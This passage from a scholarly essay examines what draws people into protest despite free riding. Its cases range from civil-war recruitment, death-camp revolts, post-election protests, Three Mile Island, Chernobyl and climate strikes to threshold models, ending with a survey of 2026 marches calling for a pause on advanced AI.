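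Selfish people might still act if the threat falls on a group so small that each member makes a difference, or if it makes staying home as dangerous as acting. They might also act if the threat lets everyone see at the same moment that others are ready to act, which makes joining safer.

Suppose one person's attendance raises the chance of success by one divided by the number of people in the group. If each person has $5,000 at stake, attending is worth $40 in a group of 125 and more in a smaller one. Now suppose the town's whole $50 million loss falls on the 125 people who live beside the site. Each stands to lose $400,000, so attending is worth $400,000 ÷ 125 = $3,200. Concentrating the same harm on fewer people raises both each person's stake and their influence, but 125 people may be too few to stop anything.

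### When staying home is no safer

These calculations assume that people who stay home are safe from the authorities, but in many civil wars they aren't. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, argued that scholars of rebellion had compared the dangers of fighting with the safety of staying home, which often did not exist. If a farmer has a 4 percent chance of dying as a rebel and a 4 percent chance of dying on the farm, joining the rebels makes him no less safe. Even a weak motive might then be enough for him to join.

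Bystanders can be easy victims because guerrillas hide among civilians. An army that can't tell the two apart may kill people for living in the wrong village or being young men. Rebels get warnings and hiding places from their organization, while people with no connection to it may see no reason to run. A Greek villager recalled a German raid that caught the men who had nothing to do with the partisans. The partisans' helpers had been leaving the village every night to sleep outside.

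Kalyvas and Kocher found a similar pattern in the records of the Phoenix Program, through which the United States and South Vietnam tried to identify clandestine Vietcong agents and capture or kill them. From 1971, the program counted a suspect as confirmed if three independent sources, or one irrefutable source, had named them.

| Fate, from January 1971 | Confirmed (8,079 people) | Unconfirmed (50,889 people) |
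|---|---|---|
| Killed | 4.5% | 20.3% |
| Captured | 1.3% | 32.2% |
| Defected | 0.2% | 15.3% |
| Still at large | 93.9% | 32.1% |

People under weaker suspicion were more than four times as likely to die as confirmed suspects. Kalyvas and Kocher infer that most of the confirmed suspects were real agents, who knew how to hide, and that many of the others were innocent. Some informants had named personal enemies or families they owed money to. Using a simple model, Kalyvas and Kocher estimate that the program captured or killed at least 38 innocent people for every real agent.

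That ratio is less certain than the table. The model assumes that the gap between the columns comes from the share of innocent people in each, which is the point in dispute. The gap could also arise because confirmation took time, making suspects who lived longer more likely to be confirmed. Kalyvas and Kocher reply that officials kept adding to the files of captured suspects, yet confirmed even fewer of them than of the dead. This is a good reply, but officials also updated the files of suspects still at large nearly twice as often as those of the dead, so record-keeping may explain part of the gap.

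Everyone in the Phoenix files was already a suspect, so the files can't show how much danger an ordinary farmer faced. To measure that danger, Kalyvas and Kocher turned to the Argolid, a region of southern Greece where communist-led partisans fought the Germans and local militias in 1943 and 1944. They estimate that the two sides together killed 4.8 percent of civilian men of military age. Of about 800 local fighters on both sides, 34 died, or 4.25 percent.

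The difference in death rates is too small to support Kalyvas and Kocher's conclusion that fighting was safer than staying out of it. If fighters had died at the civilian rate, about 39 would have died instead of 34. The figure of 500 rebels is also doubtful, because it seems to be the strength of a regiment that also recruited in neighboring Korinthia. If only half its men came from the Argolid, 8 percent of the local rebels died. A more cautious conclusion is that staying home protected men much less than the usual theory assumes.

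Even when people have little to lose by joining, not all of them do. Kalyvas and Kocher suggest this is because rebels with few weapons turn people away and protect only those who earn it. In Vietnam, the Vietcong made people who evaded its taxes stay in hamlets that the government was shelling. Safety thus became one of Olson's selective incentives. When rebels are too weak to protect anyone, civilians tend to flee or go over to the government, as many did in Guatemala and Peru.

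Most protest differs from insurgency because people can make themselves much safer by staying home. Kalyvas and Kocher accept that this is true of riots and violent demonstrations, except for people the rioters are hunting. Their argument therefore helps explain how insurgencies find recruits, but not why a selfish person would join a march.

### Revolts in ghettos and death camps

Prisoners in the Nazi death camps could expect to die if they did nothing, yet even they did not always revolt. Prisoners rose at Treblinka in August 1943 and at Sobibór that October. At Auschwitz, the main underground never launched a general revolt, although members of the Sonderkommando, prisoners whom the SS forced to work at the crematoria, rose in October 1944.

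Maher (2010), in *Threat, Resistance, and Collective Action*, studied how everyday resistance turns into open revolt by comparing the resistance groups at Treblinka, Sobibór and Auschwitz and how prisoners there perceived the threat. The history fits a threat-based explanation fairly well. Treblinka and Sobibór existed almost entirely to kill people, and once fewer trains arrived, the remaining workers had good reason to think they would be next. Auschwitz was also a vast labor camp, where some prisoners could hope to outlive the war, though the Sonderkommando had little such hope.

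Free riding was scarcely possible at Sobibór. The revolt was a mass escape in which about 300 of some 600 prisoners got out and perhaps 50 survived the war. Those odds were poor, but the SS killed the prisoners who stayed behind, so nobody could benefit from the revolt without joining the escape. The prisoners needed one another to overwhelm the guards, but each also had a private reason to run.

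Einwohner and Maher (2011), in *Threat Assessment and Collective-Action Emergence*, compared two places where Jews revolted, the Warsaw Ghetto and Sobibór, with two where they did not, the Łódź Ghetto and the Bełżec death camp. They found mass resistance only when and where people had correctly assessed the threat. They divided that assessment into five dimensions, which events in the four places can illustrate:

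- *Severity* is how much harm people expect. Many Jews in Warsaw at first took deportation to mean forced labor in the east, and later understood that it meant death.
- *Temporality* is when they expect the harm. At Sobibór, the falling number of transports in 1943 suggested that the SS would soon close the camp.
- *Applicability* is whether they think the threat applies to them. In September 1942 the Germans deported children, the old and the sick from Łódź, so a healthy worker might have thought that deportation was for other people.
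- *Malleability* is whether they think they can do anything to change the outcome. Chaim Rumkowski, who headed the Jewish administration in Łódź, hoped that hard work would make the ghetto too useful to destroy.
- *Credibility* is whether they believe what they hear about the threat. The Germans told the last workers at Bełżec that they were going to Germany, then took them to Sobibór and shot them. Survivors of Sobibór recalled finding notes of warning in the dead workers' clothes.

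Malleability can discourage revolt as well as encourage it. If people believe they can save themselves by working hard, rebelling means giving up that chance. This belief was not obviously foolish in Łódź, since the ghetto there lasted until August 1944, more than a year longer than Warsaw's.

Four cases can't show that a correct assessment caused the revolts, because the places differed in other ways. Fighters in Warsaw had youth movements, political parties and some contact with the Polish underground, while the Germans had sealed off Łódź much more tightly. Alexander Pechersky, who led the Sobibór revolt, was a Soviet officer who had arrived with other prisoners of war only weeks before. He had learned to fight in an army, so his experience fits Finkel's phoenix effect only loosely, but skill clearly mattered as well as knowledge. Many fighters in Warsaw also expected to die whatever they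 did and spoke of dying with honor, so a calculation of personal survival can't explain their decision to fight.

Soyer (2014), in *We Knew Our Time Had Come*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion about the effect of threat from interviews with Jews who had lived in three smaller ghettos. People under extreme oppression normally used whatever they had to protect their families and closest companions. In Piotrków and Tarnów, individual strategies seemed to offer those few people the best chance. In Lachwa, people revolted because the threat was unmistakable and collective resistance seemed to be the only way to protect their families and companions.

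Interviews of this kind reach only survivors, who may remember individual strategies as more promising than they looked to those who died. Even so, the interviews provide evidence of an alternative to protest that discussions of free riding often leave out. People who don't join a revolt may be spending all their time and money on getting a family member out.

### Why a large public is different

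These cases are a limited guide to how a country of many millions would respond to a threat. The prisoners at Sobibór lived together and could plan face to face. There were only a few hundred of them, so each additional person willing to attack a guard mattered. They also had nowhere to go. People with contaminated water can usually buy bottled water, move away or wait for more evidence, so a threat has to seem very bad before protest looks like a better use of their time.

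Even a deadly threat leaves people a reason to free ride if taking part doesn't make them any safer than those who stay out. Suppose a failing dam will drown a city of two million unless the government repairs it. The flood would kill people who had marched for repairs along with those who had not, so marching gives nobody extra protection. At Sobibór, by contrast, a prisoner had to take part in the escape to have any chance of living.

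The five dimensions probably apply beyond the revolts. People near the dam also have to believe the engineers, think the flood will reach their own street, expect it soon, and judge that pressure on the government could prevent it. These beliefs would give them a reason to want the protest to succeed, but they would still need a reason to go themselves and some sign that others were going too.

### Stolen elections

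Political scientist Joshua Tucker (2019) argues that a stolen election can give people such a sign. He first developed this explanation for the "colored revolutions", in which protests after fraudulent elections brought down governments in Serbia (2000), Georgia (2003), Ukraine (2004) and Kyrgyzstan (2005).

Tucker starts with the everyday abuses that people put up with in a corrupt state. A driver who refuses to bribe a traffic policeman faces the consequences alone and has almost no chance of changing how the police behave. One Moscow driver who refused to pay $100 ended up paying $200 at the police station. Millions of people may resent such treatment, but it happens to them on different days and in different places.

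A stolen election wrongs much of the country at once, so it can serve as what theorists call a *focal point*, an obvious time and place for people to act together without agreeing beforehand. Each person is safer in a larger crowd. Suppose the police can arrest 500 people in a night and each arrest costs the person arrested $2,000. The expected cost per person falls from $1,000 in a crowd of 1,000 to $10 in a crowd of 100,000.

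A successful protest would also achieve more than usual, because reversing the electoral fraud would replace the government. People can't put off protesting until next year, because the declared winners will soon take office. Foreign observers may make the government more reluctant to shoot. If the opposition has united behind one candidate, people are likely to get clear instructions on where to go and what to demand.

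These are good reasons to expect protest after fraud, but most of them help with a *coordination problem* more than with free riding. A woman who will go to the square if 50,000 others go has a coordination problem, because she wants to take part but not in a small and vulnerable crowd. News of the fraud may be enough to get her to go. Her brother is a free rider, because he would rather watch on television however many people go. Tucker concedes that fraud doesn't explain why the 100,001st protester would leave a warm home to join the first 100,000. The deadline helps a little, since people who care about the result know that the protest must grow quickly or fail.

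The four revolutions are also a favorable sample, because all of them succeeded and security forces held back from armed attacks on the crowds in each. Georgian and Ukrainian activists had already trained in Serbia, so the signal reached people who were prepared for it. Protesters in Belarus failed to overturn an election in March 2006. By Tucker's reasoning, a failure should discourage people elsewhere because it lowers their estimate of the chance of winning.

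Little, Tucker and LaGatta later built a formal model in which elections produce the information that lets power change hands peacefully and by the rules. They used it to explain why reports of fraud are so often central to post-election protests, and concluded that rules may be unenforceable without election monitors. This seems right, though incomplete. Rumors of fraud circulate after many elections, and people who only suspect fraud can't be sure that their neighbors do too.

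### An experiment in Hong Kong

If people mainly need to know that others will come, telling them to expect a larger crowd should bring more of them out. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested this with students at a Hong Kong university before the pro-democracy march of July 1, 2016. A week before the march, they asked each student whether he or she planned to go and what share of the other students in the study planned to. The true share was 17 percent. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students this figure, and two weeks after the march they asked who had gone.

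The information led students who had guessed too low to raise their forecast of actual turnout among participants by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with similar students who weren't told. Those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 9.5 points. Attendance in each group then moved in the opposite direction to its forecast.

| Student's earlier guess | Told the true share? | Students | Attended |
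|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | No | 288 | 10 (3.5%) |
| Too low | Yes | 585 | 8 (1.4%) |
| Too high | No | 113 | 1 (0.9%) |
| Too high | Yes | 248 | 18 (7.3%) |

Students were less likely to attend when they learned that more of the others planned to go, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. Being studied is unlikely to explain this result, because students who wanted to please the researchers or follow the crowd would have done the opposite.

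However, only 37 of the 1,234 students attended. The drop among low guessers is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The rise among high guessers is much clearer, but it depends on a comparison group in which one student attended, although about a quarter had planned to. If three more had attended, the estimated effect would have been 3.7 percentage points instead of 6.4.

It is also unclear how much of this was free riding. The students thought a larger march was more likely to succeed, so a free rider who expected a large turnout would see less need to join. But they also thought a larger march was more likely to provoke a violent crackdown, and staying home for fear of the police isn't free riding. Cantoni and colleagues suggest another motive, which is that turning up at a small march may show a person's convictions more clearly than joining a huge one. They did find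 that, among students with similar political views, those who cared more about others were more likely to protest, as we would expect if people saw the march as a collective good.

Cantoni and colleagues think that expecting a crowd is more likely to draw people out when a single protest will end in either the fall of a dictator or the crushing of the movement. Hong Kong's march, where expecting a crowd kept some people away, took place every year as part of a long movement, under a government that still protected basic rights of speech and association. Kyiv in 2004 was much closer to the decisive kind of protest than Hong Kong in 2016, so the experiment limits Tucker's argument without refuting it.

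The history of the same march offers better evidence about acute threats. It took place every July 1, so people in Hong Kong knew when to turn out whether or not they faced a new threat. Yet a university polling program put attendance at 462,000 in 2003 and 17,000 in 2008, and only 26,000 people came in 2016. In 2003 the government was trying to pass a national security bill that many residents saw as a danger to their civil liberties, and it withdrew the bill after the march. Very large crowds also came out in 2012, over a government plan for compulsory "moral and national" education in schools, and in 2014, over a plan to let a pro-Beijing committee choose the candidates for the city's leader.

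Other things contributed, especially in 2003, when Hong Kong was just emerging from the SARS epidemic and a slump. But the pattern suggests that a specific threat can draw large crowds despite the temptation to free ride. Concern for others explains crowds that large better than selfishness does, because people who care a little about their neighbors have more reason to march when their neighbors have more to lose.

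Such a march may also reduce later free riding. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) used indirect payments to get randomly chosen Hong Kong students to attend one protest. These students were more likely to attend another a year later, though their political beliefs and preferences had not changed. The effect could be larger or smaller for people who first come out because of a threat, since they may have stronger motives than students who come for money.

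## Do gradual harms mobilize people, or only sudden ones?

The gradual pollution of a river may eventually do more damage than the bill that drew mass protests in Hong Kong in 2003, but it has no text, sponsor or timetable, as the bill did. If people mobilize only against sudden harms, some of the worst harms may never meet mass opposition.

### Three Mile Island before and after the accident

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. More than 100,000 people left the area, most for a few days. In *Resource Mobilization and Citizen Protest in Communities around Three Mile Island*, the sociologist Edward Walsh (1981) called the accident a *suddenly imposed grievance*, one that an outside event forces on a community all at once.

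The Three Mile Island plant had run for several years with little local protest. Koopmans and Duyvendak recount in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995) that Walsh found a strong increase in anti-nuclear mobilization around Harrisburg after the accident. This is hard to reconcile with McCarthy and Zald's assumption that discontent is always plentiful. Residents had much the same money, churches and clubs after the accident as before it, so new resources can't easily explain why so many of them began to organize.

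*Catastrophe and Control* (Roush, 1994), a history of technological disasters, describes how residents mobilized after the accident at Three Mile Island. A small group called Three Mile Island Alert had been warning people about the plant from a basement apartment since 1977, but many residents saw the anti-nuclear movement as a radical fringe. After the accident, thousands of people joined the group or one of the four other main groups that soon formed. It also helped that Three Mile Island Alert's number came right after the plant's in the phone book, so many people trying to call the utility reached the group instead. On May 6, several hundred residents were honorary leaders of an anti-nuclear rally of about 150,000 people in Washington.

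Across the country, the Three Mile Island accident seems to have changed what people did more than what they thought. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that a Harris poll in October 1978 found Americans opposed to a nuclear plant in their own community by 56 percent to 35, a sharp reversal of earlier results. A poll that repeated the question shortly after the accident found virtually no change. Opposition had therefore grown gradually, without any disaster on this scale, and the accident gave people who were already opposed a reason to act.

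Existing organizations also helped. The Harvard Crimson's *Boston Nuclear Fallout* describes a rally of 2,500 people on Boston Common that the Clamshell Alliance, an established anti-nuclear group, had planned only two days earlier. Walsh himself thought that groups form more easily where "an organized protest ideology is already available", and *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985) applies this idea to disputes over radioactive waste.

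The plant's owner wanted to restart Unit 1, the undamaged reactor next to the one that had melted. Walsh and Warland (1983), in *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident*, found that even near the plant, 87 percent of the residents who opposed the restart belonged to no group working against it. The most common reason, given by just over a quarter, was that they hadn't known of one. Only about a quarter were the self-interested free riders Olson described.

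Walsh and Warland counted everyone outside the organizations as a free rider, including anyone who went to a rally on their own, so the figure exaggerates how passive people were. If 13 percent of opponents joined a group, that is also far more than we would expect from the incinerator calculation. Some of them seem to have joined without much help from existing ties. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) compared four protest groups that formed after the accident and found that recruitment was less likely to follow established social networks in two of the communities. A severe enough shock may bring strangers together, which an organization would otherwise have to do.

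### One radioactive cloud over four countries

Three Mile Island is a single case, so it can't show what the same shock would have done elsewhere. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986, comes closer to an experiment because it worried much of Europe at the same time. If sudden grievances are enough to produce protest, people in neighboring countries should have reacted similarly.

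Koopmans and Duyvendak used one national newspaper per country to count anti-nuclear protests in West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland from 1975 to 1989. After Chernobyl, protest surged in West Germany, with mass demonstrations, blockades and sabotage of electricity pylons. Switzerland had a few large demonstrations. In France, the number of protests rose slightly but the number of protesters hardly changed. In the Netherlands, neither number rose, and a few dozen people came to the rallies.

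Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute the difference to national politics and to whether protest was already under way. The German movement was already campaigning against a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the disaster. The main opposition party opposed the plant, and some politicians in the governing parties had doubts about it. The French movement had been weak since the Socialists took office in 1981, and all the major parties supported nuclear power. In the Netherlands, where an election was near, the government quickly postponed a decision on two new power stations, which removed the most obvious target for protest.

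One problem with the comparison is that France and the Netherlands received smaller average doses of radiation than Germany and Switzerland. Koopmans and Duyvendak reply that nobody could have known this in the first weeks, when a change in the wind could contaminate a safe district. But people couldn't see or feel radiation, so they depended on officials for information. On the German side of one bridge over the Rhine, the authorities kept children off the grass and lettuces went uneaten, while on the French side the authorities declared very similar lettuces harmless. Many French people may therefore have stayed home because they didn't think they had a grievance, rather than because they lacked a movement or an opportunity.

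A sudden harm wasn't enough on its own to mobilize people. The same explosion drew huge crowds where a campaign was under way but almost nobody where the movement had collapsed, much as the organizational view would predict.

### Why slow harm is harder to resist

Einwohner and Maher studied revolts using five dimensions of threat, including how soon people expect a harm and whether they think it applies to them. These two dimensions suggest why gradual harm mobilizes people poorly, since people expect it later rather than now and it is rarely clear whom it will affect.

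Its lack of a date invites people to put things off. Suppose pollution will cost each resident of a town $5,000 over 20 years, or about $21 a month, and a single protest would stop it. Going costs each person $40. To leave free riding aside, let the town decide as a body. Protesting is obviously worthwhile, but suppose people feel a cost that falls today as twice as large as the same cost next month. Going today then feels like $80, while going next month feels like

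$40 + $21 = $61,

which is the evening's cost plus another month of pollution. So the town waits. Next month it faces the same choice and waits again, always meaning to go soon, until the whole $5,000 is gone. A county that schedules a hearing on an incinerator takes away the option of going next month.

Slow harm also tends to lack a clear culprit. In *Flammable* (2009), Javier Auyero and Débora Swistun studied a shantytown of that name beside a petrochemical complex on the edge of Buenos Aires. Swistun had grown up there. The air, water and soil were badly polluted, and in one health study half of the children tested had raised blood lead levels, compared with 17 percent in a poor neighborhood elsewhere. Yet the residents did not form a movement against the pollution.

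Auyero and Swistun found that people were unsure how dangerous the place was, what was making their children ill and who was responsible. The pollution had built up over decades while daily life went on, so events seldom forced anyone to reconsider. Officials announced studies and relocations that came to little, doctors gave conflicting advice, and lawyers raised hopes of compensation. Auyero and Swistun call the effect of all this a "labor of confusion". Shell, which ran the refinery next door, also provided jobs and local aid. Many residents waited for someone else to decide their future.

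Researchers usually find their cases by looking for protests, so a close study of a place where people had strong reasons to mobilize and didn't is very useful. But a study of one neighborhood can't show how often pollution leads to confusion instead of protest.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

People may also stop noticing a harm because their idea of normal changes along with it. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how fast this happens with the weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts made in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. They compared each week's temperature with the 1980s average for the same place and time of year.

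People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but the effect wore off where the same unusual temperatures recurred. In the coldest weeks of the year, people in counties that had been colder than their old average for more than five years in a row no longer commented on the cold. The effect seemed to fade even faster for hot, humid weather, though that estimate is less precise. People apparently judged the weather against what they remembered from two to eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most.

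The consequences for a steady trend are easy to work out. Suppose the climate warms by 0.05°C a year, or 4°C over 80 years, and people expect the weather of about four years ago. The gap between what they get and what they expect is then

4 × 0.05°C = 0.2°C.

The gap between actual temperatures and what people have come to expect is 0.2°C in the first decade and still 0.2°C in the eighth, when the world is 4°C hotter. Temperatures normally vary by more than that from year to year, so some years will seem cool. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimates to simulations of a century with high emissions, 26 percent of years were cooler than people would have come to expect.

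Moore and colleagues also measured how positive or negative people's posts were, leaving out any that mentioned the weather. Extreme temperatures made the posts more negative, and this effect did not fade, even after five to ten years. People had stopped talking about the weather, but it was still making them unhappy. The riders in the earlier example of the late bus may likewise have stopped mentioning the delay while still experiencing it as a loss.

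Posting about the weather is very different from protesting about it. Because the data cover less than three years, the estimates come from comparing places with different histories rather than following people as they adjusted. The study also covers only ordinary temperatures, and Moore and colleagues point out that storms, droughts, wildfires and floods may be harder to get used to. Many people experience gradual climate change as a fire or a flood. Snow and his colleagues, who traced movements to disrupted routines, would expect protest to follow such events.

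### Turning a trend into an event

Gradual harm has nevertheless produced some large movements. In *Ecological Threat and the Founding of U.S. National Environmental Movement Organizations* (2011), the sociologists Erik Johnson and Scott Frickel linked the founding of national environmental groups between 1962 and 1998 to ecological decline. In their definition, which Almeida quotes, an ecological threat is the harm that environmental damage does, or is believed to do, to nature, people's health or society. Most such damage accumulates over years.

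Founding an organization is not mass mobilization, though. A few dozen biologists and lawyers who read the data every year can start a national group while the rest of the public notices nothing. Slow harm probably has a political effect most easily by prompting the few people who track it to build organizations that can mobilize large numbers of people later.

To mobilize people against a gradual harm, organizers need to give them a date. On the first Earth Day, April 22, 1970, perhaps 20 million Americans took part in events about pollution that had been getting worse for decades. The New York climate march of September 2014 coincided with a United Nations summit in the city, and Almeida counts more than 2,000 other events around the world. In both cases, organizers chose and publicized a day, so people didn't have to decide for themselves when to start.

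The climate strikes of 2019 are the best evidence that a gradual harm can mobilize large numbers of people. In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, a 15-year-old in Stockholm, began skipping school to sit outside the Swedish parliament, and after that year's election she returned every Friday. Students in other countries copied her. Organizers counted more than six million participants over about a week of strikes around a United Nations summit in September 2019. Organizers' counts tend to be too high, but even half that number would make these the largest climate protests up to that time.

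The strikers made the threat seem less gradual in several ways. Missing school on a Friday gave the protest a fixed time and made it easy for classmates to see who had gone. The strikers also had a deadline. In October 2018 the United Nations' panel of climate scientists had reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030. Many activists shortened this to "twelve years left", which misstates the science, since damage increases gradually and does not begin in 2030, but gave people a date to act by. The strikers also blamed specific actors, the governments that had promised to act and hadn't.

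The warming itself can't explain the timing of the strikes, because the world was no hotter in 2019 than in 2016. Proponents of sudden triggers could also point to the record heat wave and severe forest fires in Sweden in the month before Thunberg's first strike. The strikes therefore show that organizers can supply much of what a trend lacks, but not that people respond to a trend on its own.

Experiments on how people read climate data suggest one way to make a gradual harm more noticeable. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, showed people one of two charts about a fictional town. One chart showed the town's winter temperatures over the years, and the other showed only whether its lake had frozen each winter. The two trends were equally strong. People who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more,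 by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate difference. They even thought the temperature had changed more, although their chart contained no temperatures.

In another experiment with about 400 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a sudden shift, and they agreed more closely on the year it happened. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the work, calls the shift an "illusion" because the change was gradual. The researchers got the idea partly from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, where one of them learned from older residents and newspaper archives how much skating had declined over a century.

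The researchers say it is not yet known whether such charts lead anyone to act, and another study gives some reason for doubt. *Know Your Stripes* tested a popular graphic that shows each year's global temperature as a colored stripe. People seeing it for the first time gave higher but less accurate estimates of past and future warming. The effect may not outlast the first viewing, which suggests that people can get used to the graphic as they do to warming itself. Residents may also mourn a lake that no longer freezes but have no one to petition about it, whereas the strikers could protest outside a parliament.

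### How a steady harm can produce a sudden crowd

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that a sudden crowd need not have a sudden cause, although the discussion so far has treated one as a sign of the other. His model uses thresholds like those in Kurzman's account of Iran.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, and with two people rioting, so does the person with threshold 2. The process continues until all 100 have joined.

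Suppose one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same. The instigator still starts, but nobody in the square is willing to join just one other person, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51, and the number of rioters has fallen from 100 to 1. If instead one person's threshold rises from 50 to 51, the riot stops at 50 people. A reporter who saw only the results would probably describe an enraged town when all 100 people riot and a lone vandal when only one does, though the two crowds are almost identical.

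The same arithmetic applies to slow harm. Suppose 100 people have thresholds from 5 to 104, and a steadily worsening harm lowers everyone's threshold by one each year. After four years the thresholds run from 1 to 100, and still nobody will protest first. In the fifth year they run from 0 to 99, and all 100 people come out. The harm grew by the same amount that year as in any other, so anyone looking for an event that set off the protest would find none. A gap like the one in Granovetter's second crowd would delay the full protest only until the sixth year.

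The outcome changes if people get used to the harm. Suppose only the last four years of worsening affect them, roughly as with the weather in Moore and colleagues' data. Their thresholds fall by four, to between 1 and 100, and stay there, so the square remains empty however bad things get. But an accident that lowers everyone's threshold by one more, even for a day, brings out all 100 people. The accident would look like the whole explanation, even though it would have brought out nobody four years earlier. Something like this may have happened in 1979, after opposition to nuclear plants had already grown.

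This model is very simplified. It assumes that everyone can see the whole crowd, that people join one after another, and that the police do nothing. A larger problem is that nobody has a good way to measure thresholds before a protest. The model helps explain why large protests surprise people, but it is hard to prove wrong because almost any outcome fits some set of thresholds.

The economist Timur Kuran (1991), in *Now Out of Never*, used a similar model to explain why almost nobody foresaw the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe. People who live under a government that punishes dissent often claim in public to support it even if they privately oppose it, which Kuran called *preference falsification*. Private discontent can grow for years without any outward sign. As it grows, people need to see fewer others speak up before they do so themselves, but each still thinks that most others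 are content. Then a few people take the risk, others see them and join in, and the government loses within weeks the support it had seemed to have for decades.

A survey that Kuran cites fits this account. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether they had expected a year earlier that such a revolution would happen. Only 5 percent said yes, and 76 percent said it had completely surprised them. People usually remember having seen things coming, so the share who were surprised may have been even higher. But besides the change in private discontent, the Soviet Union had also come to look unwilling to intervene by the time of the revolution, an opening that would lower people's thresholds too.

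Kuran's model seems to fit dictatorships better than places where people can complain freely and pollsters can ask their opinions. A milder version might still apply to gradual harm in a democracy. If people stop talking about unusual heat while it still makes them miserable, each of them has less evidence that others mind. They would then underestimate how many others might join a protest, even if they didn't fear the police. This is speculative, but researchers could test it by asking people how much a slow harm bothers them and how much they think it bothers their neighbors.

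### How long protest lasts after a trigger

A *trigger event* is a single public event after which protest rises sharply. The rise is often short. After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on May 25, 2020, protest in the United States peaked within two weeks. According to *Black Lives Matter May Be the Largest Movement in U.S. History* (The New York Times, 2020), half a million people turned out in nearly 550 places on June 6. By late summer the crowds in most cities were much smaller.

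The political economist Anthony Downs (1972) described in *Up and Down with Ecology* how public attention to a problem rises and fades. A dramatic event alarms people and makes them enthusiastic about solving the problem. They then realize how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, and their attention drifts to a newer problem. Downs noted that institutions set up during the enthusiastic phase often survive, so the problem still gets more attention than it did before. His account covers public interest in general and does not estimate how long a protest is likely to last.

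Roush reports that opposition to restarting Unit 1 at Three Mile Island stayed at about 70 percent in local surveys for six years. In May 1982, residents of three nearby counties voted two to one against the restart in a nonbinding referendum. That November, about 1,500 people attended a hearing in Harrisburg with the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which would decide whether to allow the restart.

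Turnout depended heavily on whether something was about to happen at the plant. About 250 people protested on the sixth anniversary of the accident in March 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *250 Stage Nuclear Protests at Three Mile Island Plant*. Two months later the commission voted to allow the restart, and hundreds of people blocked the plant's gates that evening. Police arrested 82 of them. Residents were no more opposed in May than in March, but they now had a decision to resist.

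The fight therefore lasted so long largely because regulators and courts moved slowly and kept setting new dates. It ended when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case and the reactor started up in October 1985. The climate strikes are harder to judge because the pandemic stopped large gatherings in early 2020, and nobody knows how quickly the strikes would have faded otherwise.

Anniversary turnout gives a rough idea of how much activism remained at Three Mile Island in later years. WITF's *A symbolic act of civil disobedience at Three Mile Island vigil* (2019) describes a vigil at the plant that year attended by fewer than two dozen people. They met at 3:52 in the morning, the time of the accident, which probably kept some people away. Unit 1 closed the same year for economic reasons.

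In September 2024, Constellation Energy, which owns Three Mile Island's Unit 1, announced that it would restart the reactor to supply Microsoft's data centers. The following spring, activists rallied against the plan in the state capitol, as Finnerty (2025) reports in *Activists protest restart of nuclear plant*. Their spokesman, from Three Mile Island Alert, which began warning people about the plant two years before the accident, said they would challenge the restart in court.

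## What has brought people out against AI so far

By early December 2026, the campaign group PauseAI's largest march against advanced AI had drawn about 1,000 people. Residents of many American towns had also fought AI data centers, often successfully, and film and television workers had gone on strike for months, partly because of AI. Far more people worry about AI than have taken part in any of these actions.

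### Marches and walkouts in 2026

PauseAI wants governments to halt development of the most powerful AI systems until they can be controlled. Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that only two people came to the group's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023.

On February 28, 2026, PauseAI and several other groups marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. The coalition also wanted the British government to back citizens' assemblies on AI with binding powers, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). In Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, PauseAI's global head, Maxime Fournes, tells the marchers that their concerns range from safety to labor, democracy and art, but that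 they have all concluded AI should slow down.

American activists tried a national protest on October 20. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) describes rallies in 50 cities and college campuses, where people called for a freeze on AI development and for Congress to regulate it. The organizer was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions launched in August. Students around Boston planned a mass walkout, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026).

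The word "freeze" recalls the campaign of the early 1980s to stop the nuclear arms race. That campaign helped bring as many as a million people to New York's Central Park in June 1982, and Lovely (2026) looked to it for lessons in *Freeze AI!*, a few weeks before the walkout.

Two more London marches followed, both from the BBC's headquarters to the prime minister's residence in Downing Street. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* describes the crowd at the first, on November 21, as mostly young. PauseAI UK called the march to demand a treaty that would temporarily stop the training of the most advanced models. One marcher compared the proposal to the worldwide ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

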